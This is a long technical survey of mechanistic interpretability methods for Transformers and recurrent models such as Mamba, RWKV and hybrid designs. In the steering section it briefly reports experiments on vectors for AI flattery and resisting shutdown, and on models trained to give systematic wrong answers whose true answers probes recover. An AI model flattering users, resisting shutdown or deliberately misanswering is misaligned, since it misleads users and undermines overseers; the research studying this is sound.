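The formula also separates two parts of a head. The query and key matrices determine where it attends, and the output and value matrices determine what it moves from there. Elhage and colleagues call these parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit. In a one-layer model, each is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the attention score between two tokens, and the OV table gives the effect of attending to a token on the logit of each possible next token.

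The tables can reveal errors that would be puzzling from the model's outputs alone. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK table makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV table then raises both "mind" and "bay" regardless of which word attended. Such mistakes were common in the models' weights.

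With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare this understanding to being able to query a large database without being able to keep its contents in mind. Using a summary statistic, they still found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied, raising the probability of the tokens they attended to.

### What the formula leaves out

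Because of the softmax, each attention weight in the formula depends on all the visible tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore run the model once, save its attention weights, and hold them fixed in a second run. With the weights fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The resulting contributions describe the text as written, so subtracting a token's contribution can have a different effect from deleting the token. If we subtract the contribution of "river" in the table, "lends" leads by 0.24. Deleting "river" from the text makes the softmax give most of its weight to "bank", and "lends" then leads by 1.11.

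Layer normalization causes a similar problem because it divides a vector by a number that depends on the whole vector. If another component doubles the spread of the stream, every contribution counts half as much. Analysts can deal with this by freezing the divisor too.

The most serious omission is the feed-forward networks, which hold about two-thirds of a standard Transformer's parameters. They are nonlinear, so their outputs don't split into one part per input. Elhage and colleagues left them out and trained special attention-only models, which they acknowledged was a major weakness. Analysts who leave out the feed-forward networks can understand less than the remaining third of the parameters, because many attention heads interact with those networks.

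### Induction heads

In a two-layer model, a second-layer head can compute its queries, keys or values from what a first-layer head wrote to the residual stream. In small attention-only models, this mainly produces induction heads, which continue a pattern of the form "A B … A" with "B".

In the text "Aunt Sally waved. Aunt" (with the full stop left out for simplicity), a head in the first layer attends from each token to the previous one and writes the previous token's identity into the stream. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from this added information and its query from the current token, "Aunt".

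| | Aunt | Sally | waved | Aunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, used for the key | – | Aunt | Sally | waved |
| Matches the query "Aunt" | no | yes | no | no |
| Content of the value | Aunt | Sally | waved | Aunt |

The key at "Sally" matches the query, so the head attends there, copies "Sally" and raises its logit. The same two heads complete any repeated pair, including random tokens that never occurred together in training. One ordinary attention layer can't do this, because its key at "Sally" contains no information about "Aunt". The attention maps alone would also mislead an analyst, because the first head's map shows only that it attends to the previous token, which doesn't reveal its role in the prediction.

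The original diagram of the connections between heads was wrong because of a software bug. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit is not as simple as it first appeared.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, which they measured as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token of a text. They followed 34 Transformers through training. After 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the right token was about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same short period. Neither change occurred in one-layer models.

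One example of the heads' effect during this period comes from the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The models got better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which had occurred earlier, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key of the current token with that of the previous one:

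new k_j = σ k_j + (1 − σ) k_{j−1}

Here σ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer can form an induction head. One-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. The researchers also removed heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

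The case is therefore strong for small models. For their largest models, Olsson and colleagues ran no such removal tests and had as few as 15 snapshots from training. They describe the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in these models as correlational. Models may learn to combine layers in general during this period, which would help other mechanisms as well as induction heads. The measure of in-context learning, lower loss late in a text, is also broader than learning a new task from a few examples.

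### The logit lens

Because each layer adds to the same stream, an analyst can apply the unembedding matrix to the stream before the last layer and see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. A LessWrong user called Nostalgebraist introduced this method as the logit lens. In the table for "the river bank", the stream at "bank" is (1, 1) before the attention step, so "lends" and "floods" are tied. After the attention step, the stream is (1.43, 2.76), which gives "floods" a probability of 79 percent if these are the only two words.

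The lens relies on intermediate vectors representing words in the same way as the final one. A layer may store information in a direction that the unembedding matrix can't decode until a later layer transforms it, and the lens would miss that information. The tuned lens, one of several variants that Barez and colleagues cover, learns a separate transformation for each layer. Elhage and colleagues prefer to split the stream into the contributions of individual components, because the stream's total doesn't show which head or network produced a prediction.

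Predictions seem to develop gradually. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest part of a model that approximates its full output. A small part, mostly early-layer components, was enough to reproduce the most probable words. Adding more components, mostly from later layers and increasingly attention heads, refined the rest of the distribution.

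### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a complete circuit in a model that nobody had simplified for the purpose. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its feed-forward networks are in place. A typical prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 99.3 percent of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80 percent for the same model and task, perhaps because of different prompts or a stricter criterion.)

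To find the heads responsible, they developed path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names. They then replaced a head's output with the one from the second run, but only along the direct path to a chosen target, such as the logits or another head's queries. This separates a head's direct effect on the target from effects that pass through other heads. Working backward from the logits, they arrived at this circuit:

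| Type of head | Attends from | Attends to | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is repeated |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | steers name movers away from "John" |
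| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | copies the name to the output |

("S" stands for the subject, "John".)

The induction heads unexpectedly help locate the repeated name here instead of predicting the next token. They and the duplicate-token heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with ones from sentences where the repeated name was in another position, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. It hardly changed when the replacement outputs came from sentences with different names in the same positions.

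The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It includes two heads that lower the probability of the name they attend to, and eight backup heads that take over if the name movers are missing. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. An analyst who relied on removal alone might conclude that the name movers are unimportant, although they have the largest direct effect in the intact model.

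To test the circuit as a whole, they replaced everything outside it with average activations from similar sentences. The circuit retained 87 percent of the logit difference. A complete circuit should also respond as the full model does when the same heads are removed from both. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets where the two differed by as much as 3.09, almost the full original logit difference. A much smaller circuit without the backup heads retained a similar share of the logit difference, so retaining most of it is weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

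The account also leaves out the feed-forward networks. Removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but removing all of the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) later traced the signals between heads in more detail and found more redundant paths.

The circuit finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, so the model should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, and the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. This supports the general mechanism, though they admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

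The circuit has since become a standard test for new methods, but an automated research system that appears to discover it may simply be recalling the original paper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and lists heads by number.

### What patching one position can miss

In an LSTM, an experimenter can save the entire state after the word "drink" in one run and insert it at the same point in another. Because the state is a complete summary of the earlier words, the rest of the second run continues exactly as the first would have. A Transformer has no single state that can be swapped this way, so the experimenter has to choose where to patch. The Mary sentence has 14 tokens, which gives 168 combinations of layer and position even when patching only whole residual-stream vectors.

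Suppose the experimenter patches the vectors at "drink" in every layer, using a run about Anna and Tom. If the circuit is right, the model should still output "Mary", because the name movers attend from "to" directly to the cached keys and values at "Mary", which the patch leaves unchanged. An unchanged output would therefore be consistent with the names still being available to the model when it processes "drink".

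Patching the final "to" just before the name movers could also mislead. If the patch comes from "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", the inserted vector points away from the second name. In the Mary sentence, that name is "John", so the answer should still be "Mary". If the patch comes from a version that names Tom first, the vector points away from the first name, and the answer should shift toward "John". The same position would look irrelevant in the first experiment and decisive in the second, because the inserted vector is a pointer into a cache that the experimenter hasn't changed.

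Analysts can reduce the problem by patching several positions together, using reference sentences that change one property at a time, or patching individual paths. These methods all take more experiments than replacing a single state.

### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

Whole attention heads and feed-forward networks do many unrelated jobs, so later work looked for smaller units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaced a language model's feed-forward networks with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce their outputs from units called features. Only about a hundred features are active at any position. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a topic. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

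For a given prompt, the researchers freeze the attention weights and the divisors of layer normalization, as in the 2021 work. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original. The direct effects between features are then linear, and the result is an attribution graph whose nodes are the input tokens, active features, error terms and possible output words. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the total weight of all direct paths between them. Since a graph can have millions of edges, a program removes the less important parts, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and four-fifths of the explained behavior.

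One graph shows how an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for that word's first letter, which together raise the logit of "DAG".

The graphs describe an approximation of the model. Without the error terms, the best transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. Even with the error terms, the approximation could reach the same output in a different way from the model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by changing features and comparing the effects with those the graph predicted. The predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later.

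Frozen attention leaves a larger gap, because the graphs show what a head moved between positions but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this makes the graphs "essentially useless". For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer "Sally". It omits the match on "Aunt", the central step of the induction circuit. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list but does not show how the model picked 1945.

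### Explaining where a head attends

Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the vectors at two positions:

x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_s

If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of a feature at t and a feature at s. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added these terms to attribution graphs, along with each head's share of every edge. This fills the main gap but produces many more terms. With a hundred active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 pairs.

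In the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads had high scores partly because features at the second "Aunt" matched a feature at "Sally" that represents the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads had moved the information about "Aunt" to "Sally". When the researchers reduced the name feature only where it entered the keys of these heads, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change 3 to 10 percent of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the other heads' attention. This suggests that other heads compensate, like the backup heads in GPT-2.

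When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, and other heads do so when they don't. Changing "yellow" features to "red" ones in the queries of these heads was enough to flip the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to first work out the color of a banana and then compare, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads also seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

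The explanation is still incomplete. A head's attention weight depends on the scores of all positions, so a list of terms for one score doesn't show why the other positions scored lower. In the World War II question, heads attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature, but error terms kept the researchers from tracing how the model had computed that feature. They also had to use features of the residual stream instead of a transcoder, so effects through feed-forward networks were no longer linear.

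Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of open-weight models, as Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes, and other groups have since extended the approach. Frozen attention remains common. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it to study how Google's Gemma 3 processes images and text. Three other papers deal with attention more directly:

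- *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calculates from the weights how strongly each pair of features interacts in a head, so analysts can reuse the results for any text.
- *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* identifies the signals that cause a head to attend to a position. It needs only one run of the model for each prompt, with no transcoder or patching.
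- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead, training it further until most attention connections have no effect. Far fewer connections then account for each edge in a graph.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which half of a head is harder to understand. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the QK half as already legible, because anyone can plot the attention weights, and the OV half as opaque, because the vectors it moves have no obvious meaning. The work on attribution graphs suggests the opposite. With features as units, researchers could follow what heads moved but not why they attended where they did. Plotting the attention weights doesn't explain why, because the weights are only the outcome of the QK computation.

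A more general criticism concerns standards of evidence. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims, and warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. The evidence on GPT-2 supports this concern, since a circuit that achieved 87 percent of the model's performance still failed the hardest test of completeness.

### Attention or residual connections

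If a deep language model used an LSTM instead of attention in every layer but kept its residual connections and feed-forward networks, its residual stream would still be a sum of the layers' outputs. The logit lens and virtual weights would therefore still work. Transcoders could still replace the feed-forward networks, and researchers could still trace how each transcoder feature contributes to the output at the same position.

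An LSTM's output at position t combines all the earlier tokens through gates and nonlinear functions, so it has no separate term for each source token like attention's α_ts W_O W_V x_s. There would also be no QK or OV circuits, and no induction head in its known form. Attribution graphs would need another way to draw edges between positions.

The exact accounting of Elhage and colleagues needs both attention's weighted average and a direct path from that average to the logits. In the translator of Bahdanau and colleagues, each source position also added a separate term, α_ij h_j, to the context vector, but the decoder then passed this vector through nonlinear steps on the way to the output, so analysts couldn't calculate a word's contribution by multiplying matrices. Mamba has residual connections but no attention, and researchers have looked for the indirect-object circuit there too.

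## Applying the same tools to modern recurrent language models

A method that works on Mamba can't depend on the softmax attention used in Transformers. Several other families of recurrent language model also have a residual stream but no softmax attention. Unlike LSTMs, these models update their state linearly, so developers can use a parallel scan to train versions with several billion parameters. Researchers can compare them with Transformers trained on the same text to see which methods stop working on the recurrent models.

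### Linear attention and interference

The softmax takes the exponential of every score, so a Transformer has to compare each query with each key separately. Linear attention, which Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2020, leaves out the exponential. In its simplest form, the weight of position s is the dot product k_s · q_t, and the weighted sum of values can be regrouped:

(k_1 · q_t) v_1 + … + (k_t · q_t) v_t = (v_1 k_1ᵀ + … + v_t k_tᵀ) q_t

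The part in brackets on the right doesn't contain the query. The model can therefore keep it as a matrix S and update it at each token:

S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ

output at t = S_t q_t

The size of S doesn't depend on the length of the text, so this form of attention is a recurrent network whose state is a matrix.

Suppose a text pairs "mango" with "wood", whose value is (1, 0), and "cherry" with "steel", whose value is (0, 1). The model then looks up "mango" with the query (1, 0).

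| | Keys at right angles | Overlapping keys |
|---|---|---|
| Key of "mango" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Key of "cherry" | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Rows of S after both pairs | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) |
| Output for "mango" | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) |

With overlapping keys, the output contains almost as much "steel" as "wood". *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes this interference as the central failure of linear attention. Softmax attention can avoid it by using longer queries. If the query is 20 times as long, the two scores are 20 and 16, and the softmax gives "wood" 98 percent of the weight. With the same query, linear attention outputs (20, 16), in the same proportions as before. At most 64 keys of 64 numbers each can be at right angles to one another, so some keys must overlap in any list of more than 64 pairs.

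Gated DeltaNet, a newer design, reduces interference with the delta rule. Before it stores a value, it checks what the state already returns for that key, and it writes only the difference. In its simplest form, with keys of length 1, the rule is

S_t = S_{t-1} + (v_t − S_{t-1} k_t) k_tᵀ

In the example with overlapping keys, the query (0.8, 0.6) for "cherry" now returns exactly (0, 1), where plain linear attention returns (0.8, 1). But the query for "mango" returns (0.36, 0.8), so the older pair is harder to recover. The rule helps most when a text gives an existing key a new value, because it replaces the old value instead of adding to it. As *HydraHead* (2026) explains, Gated DeltaNet also has a gate that lets outdated associations fade.

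### Where Mamba and RWKV keep their state

RWKV alternates blocks that move information between tokens, using a form of linear attention, with blocks that function like a Transformer's feed-forward network. The state is a vector in version 4 and a set of matrices in version 5.

A Mamba layer first maps the residual vector to a longer vector. A short convolution then mixes each number in that vector with the corresponding numbers at the three previous tokens. For each resulting number x_t, the layer keeps a small state vector h_t:

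h_t = A_t ⊙ h_{t-1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t + D x_t

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The entries of A_t are below 1 and determine how much of the old state remains. The layer computes A_t, B_t and C_t from its input at the current token, so what it stores and discards depends on the text. It then multiplies y_t by a gate, maps the result back to the original length and adds it to the residual stream.

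An analyst can therefore examine both the residual stream, which has a vector for each token as in a Transformer, and each layer's state, which summarizes the earlier text. The states of all layers, together with the last three inputs to each convolution, contain everything the model retains from that text. An experimenter can swap this whole memory between two runs, as with an LSTM.

### A recurrence written as an attention map

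Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed how to write Mamba's recurrence in the form of attention. If we substitute each state into the next and leave out the D term, y_t becomes a weighted sum of the inputs so far, with weights

α_ts = C_t · (A_t ⊙ A_{t-1} ⊙ … ⊙ A_{s+1} ⊙ B_s)

B_s does the job of a key and C_t the job of a query. The product of the A terms has no equivalent in attention. It measures how much of what the layer stored at position s remains at position t. For "the river bank", with a state of one number and C = 2 at "bank", an invented example gives:

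| | the | river | bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at this token | – | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B at this token | 0.2 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Share remaining at "bank" | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight α at "bank" | 0.18 | 1 | −0.8 |

These weights can be negative and don't sum to 1. They also depend on every token in between. If A at "bank" were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the weight of "river" would fall from 1 to 0.2.

A recurrent layer with a linear state update has a separate term for each source position, as a Transformer does and an LSTM does not. If an analyst freezes the weights and the gate, the layer's output is a sum over positions, so most of the exact accounting developed for Transformers also works for these layers. That accounting evidently requires linearity rather than softmax attention.

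The map has the weaknesses of an ordinary attention map and some of its own. The convolution mixes information from up to three earlier tokens into the input x_s, so a weight on "bank" partly reflects "river". Mamba's first version also has a separate map for each number in the longer vector. Analysts often average these maps, which can cancel positive and negative weights. *LaTIM* (2025) adds that attention-like maps don't show how contributions build up across layers, and proposes a method that splits the calculation by token.

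### Steering, lenses and probes

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose repeated three experiments from Transformer research on recurrent language models. The first was steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its residual stream. To compute the vector, they used two-choice questions about seven behaviors, including flattering the user and resisting shutdown. They averaged the activations at the answer letter separately for answers that show the behavior and answers that don't, then took the difference between the two averages.

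"Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?" compares steering in two pairs of models: Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a Transformer of about the same size trained on the same text, and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model and Llama 2. Steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). Because these maximums are for different behaviors, they are weak evidence about which design is easier to steer. Flattery and refusal hardly changed in several of the models. For some behaviors, steering had a smaller but more consistent effect on RWKV than on Llama 2.

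Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because their state is compressed. They computed a second vector from the states in the same way and added it to the state. This also steered the model, but changing both the state and the residual stream had only slightly more effect than changing one of them. They suggest this is because a change to the residual stream already changes the state.

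Steering through the state has a practical advantage because the state carries the change forward. Ordinary steering adds the vector at every token as the model writes. When Paulo and colleagues asked RWKV for a story about dogs, they added a "use French" vector to the state only once, just before the response, and the model wrote the story in French.

The second experiment used the tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens. Before applying the unembedding to the residual vector h, the tuned lens transforms it with a learned matrix and offset for that layer:

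TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b until the prediction is close to the model's final one. In both Mamba and RWKV, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in Transformers. But in Mamba's early layers, the lenses show the current word instead of a prediction of the next one. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of the same matrix for reading and predicting words, which is unrelated to recurrence.

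The third experiment tested whether probes can find a correct answer that the model doesn't give. Paulo and colleagues trained versions of Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. The probability that a probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, averaged over eleven tasks, ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 for Mamba and from 0.66 to 0.75 for BTLM, depending on the type of probe. The summary table lists only 0.52 for one BTLM probe, but that probe's results on the individual tasks average about 0.7. On some arithmetic tasks, the probes did no better than chance in either model.

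All three methods use the residual stream, so it makes sense that they transfer. Paulo and colleagues did not study circuits, which depend more on how information moves between tokens.

### What the state holds

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, tested how much an analyst misses by reading only the residual stream. They used the Jacobian lens, which other researchers had introduced for Transformers earlier that year but which also works on recurrent states. The lens calculates how a small change in an activation affects the final residual vectors, averages this effect over many texts, and uses the average to translate the activation into words.

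They looked for concepts that a model needs to reach an answer but doesn't output. The scores below are for a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the lens ranks the right concept closer to the top of the vocabulary.

| Task | Residual stream | State | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
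| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Word associations | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |

One prompt is a question about what lies north of the state that has the Space Needle. The prompt never names Seattle, but the lens detects "Seattle" in both the residual stream and the recurrent state once the model has processed "Needle". While the model processes the words about the northern border, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 words in the residual stream at every layer, but it remains the top-ranked word in layer 28's recurrent state until the end. For a question about the month of a birthstone, the lens detects "May" in the residual stream but never in the recurrent state. Examining the recurrent state can therefore supplement examining the residual stream, but not replace it.

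Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words. Near the end of a list, they used the lens to find an average of 6.7 earlier words in Mamba-2's state and 2.1 in the residual stream of the Transformer Pythia. Pythia stores earlier words in its key-value cache, which this lens didn't read, so the result doesn't show that Mamba-2 retains more.

Changing a concept in the state is less reliable than reading it. With an improved method of steering the state and residual stream together, Wang and Reid got the target word into Mamba-2's top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. In two-step questions, however, the models often output the new concept instead of using it. If a question asks for Einstein's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the right answer is "Isaac", but a model may output "Newton". In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of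 90 trials, and editing both the state and the residual stream produced it in none.

### Circuits without softmax attention

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied circuit analysis to a 48-layer, 370-million-parameter Mamba model, using a three-person version of the GPT-2 name task. One prompt introduces Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then describes Lauren and Isaac giving a necklace to someone, so the answer is "Lucas".

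Activation patching needed changes because in Mamba both the convolution and the state move information between positions. To cut a layer off from the earlier names, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the inputs to its convolution at every position with activations from a run with different names. The convolution comes before the state, so the state also received only the wrong names. They cut off all the layers, then reconnected them one by one, always choosing the layer that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set, and layer 39 was always reconnected first.

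They then patched the parts of layer 39's convolution that read the current token and each of the three before it, and found that the layer stores names one position late. Information about "Lucas" enters the state at the token after "Lucas", so an analyst who changed the state update only at the name itself would miss it. The researchers don't know why the model does this.

The researchers could also make the model output a different name by using average vectors for the names to change the input to layer 39's state. They needed different vectors for the first and second mention of a name. This account is less complete than the one for GPT-2 because it shows where the names go but doesn't assign a role to each component.

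According to Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, Sharma and colleagues located and changed facts in Mamba in 2024 with ROME, a method developed for Transformers. ROME normally changes a matrix in a feed-forward network, but Mamba's first version has no separate feed-forward networks, so ROME has to change a different matrix.

It is less clear whether the two designs learn the same concepts. *Towards Universality*, a 2024 paper by another group, compares features in Mamba and Transformers. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, cite this line of work as evidence of shared circuits. But *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) describes whether a limited state changes the concepts a model learns as an open question.

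Mohan and colleagues also tried to improve Mamba by steering it. Since the model has no attention heads, they used the attention-like map to combine a layer's hidden states into one vector. They looked for dimensions of this vector that varied strongly with the text and whose removal hurt predictions, and multiplied these by 2 or 5. Scores on six benchmarks rose by an average of 8.27 percent across seven models. However, they selected 668 of the 768 dimensions, or 87 percent, which is closer to amplifying the whole layer than a narrow part of it. The gain is therefore weak evidence for their explanation that these dimensions are a bottleneck.

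### Gather-and-aggregate heads

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found a mechanism that Transformers and recurrent models share. They studied MMLU, a multiple-choice test where a model must output the letter of the right option. In this mechanism, a gather head collects the content of each option at the line break that ends it. An aggregate head then reads these summaries and retrieves the right one.

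To find the heads, they removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer, until its MMLU score collapsed. In the smallest version that still worked, they kept only one head in each of the last two layers:

| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU | Tests of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 39.2% |

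Guessing on MMLU gives a score of 25 percent. Without either head, the model retained its knowledge but couldn't match an answer to its letter. A low score may therefore reflect poor retrieval rather than missing facts.

In two recurrent models, Falcon-Mamba and Llamba, a few heads also performed most of this computation. A head here is any unit that mixes information between positions, and the attention-like map makes it possible to compare these units. Their weights changed more smoothly from token to token, so they couldn't focus as sharply on one line break, and the models needed more heads for the same computation. When Bick and colleagues replaced one such head in a trained recurrent model with an attention version, the model's scores improved.

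Other researchers had concluded that recurrent models retrieve information differently from Transformers. Bick and colleagues point out that this conclusion came from models with at most three layers, trained on artificial tasks. Both findings could be right, since small models may solve a simple task without the mechanism that large ones learn from ordinary text.

### Models that combine recurrent layers with attention

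Many recent open-weight models combine recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers. Examples include:

| Model | Recurrent layers | Recurrent layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Granite-4.0-H | Mamba-2 | 9 |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | Mamba | 7 |
| RecurrentGemma | gated linear recurrence | 2 |

Kimi Linear and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and Nemotron 3.5 are also mixed models. Only the attention layers in a mixed model need a key-value cache. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that Qwen3.5's cache therefore uses about a quarter of the memory it would need with attention in every layer.

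Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested which layers find a fact hidden in a long text. They switched off all the attention heads in Jamba and two sizes of RecurrentGemma, and accuracy fell to zero in all three. Repeating the text in the prompt, which can help recurrent models, made no difference. In Jamba, about 15 percent of the attention heads were enough for almost perfect retrieval. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) found a similar division between attention and recurrence in a Transformer converted into a mix of the two. Of the 20 attention heads that remained, 11 severely damaged retrieval when switched off individually, compared with only 5 of the 492 recurrent heads.

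Michalak and Abreu conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. They switched off only attention, so their experiment shows that attention is necessary but can't show that the recurrent layers are unnecessary. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) intervened on the recurrent layers in Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H and found that these layers help determine what attention looks up.

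Zeng and colleagues used prompts that listed eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. Removing the first recurrent layer lowered accuracy to 5 percent or less in the models they studied. In Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, layer 19 is the first attention layer to retrieve the answer. They took the output of the three recurrent layers just before it, at the last token of a prompt about one key, and inserted it into a prompt about another key. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99 percent of cases.

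They got the same result by transferring only the recurrent state of those three layers and letting the second run process its own last token. When they removed the three layers' contribution from layer 19's query, the layer's attention favored the right pair much less. Removing it from the layer's attention keys made little difference. The recurrent layers evidently store which key the question is about and build the query from it, and the attention layer uses that query to look up the pair.

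Removing those three layers would not have revealed this on its own, because the model still answered every question correctly. Layer 19's attention to the right pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers compensated, much as backup heads do in GPT-2.

The mechanism also seems similar across designs. Zeng and colleagues replaced these layers in a small Granite model with the corresponding ones from Qwen3.5, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 92 percent, compared with 1 percent when they only removed the layers. In larger models, several groups of recurrent layers contribute. The task is simple, though, and *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) found that nearly half of the retrieval predictions of RecurrentGemma and a small Granite model fit none of its three categories of mechanism.

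### Which methods transfer

The transfer results mostly follow from what each method reads:

| Method | What it uses | In a recurrent model such as Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens and tuned lens | residual stream | unchanged |
| Probes and steering vectors | residual stream | unchanged, with the state as a second target |
| Removing whole layers | residual connections | unchanged |
| Attention maps | a weighted sum over positions | adapted by unrolling the recurrence |
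| Patching between positions | routes between tokens | adapted to cover the convolution and the state |
| Fact editing | a feed-forward matrix | adapted if the model has no such matrix |
| Table of attention scores for all token pairs | separate queries and keys | no counterpart |
| Replacing one token's cached key and value | key-value cache | no direct counterpart |

The table of scores has no counterpart because a recurrent weight depends on all the tokens between the two positions as well as on the pair. It is less clear whether the cache has one. A state has no separate entry for "Mary", but in Mamba an analyst can calculate what "Mary" added to the state and how much of it remains, then subtract what remains.

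Only some methods for older recurrent networks work on modern ones. Swapping the whole state works again, but searching for fixed points is much less useful. With an input of zero, every number in a Mamba state shrinks toward zero because the entries of A are below 1, so zero is the only fixed point. A layer can only approximate a line attractor, and only if some entries are very close to 1. An analyst can instead read how long a layer retains information directly from the entries of A, which correspond to the eigenvalues in the LSTM analysis.

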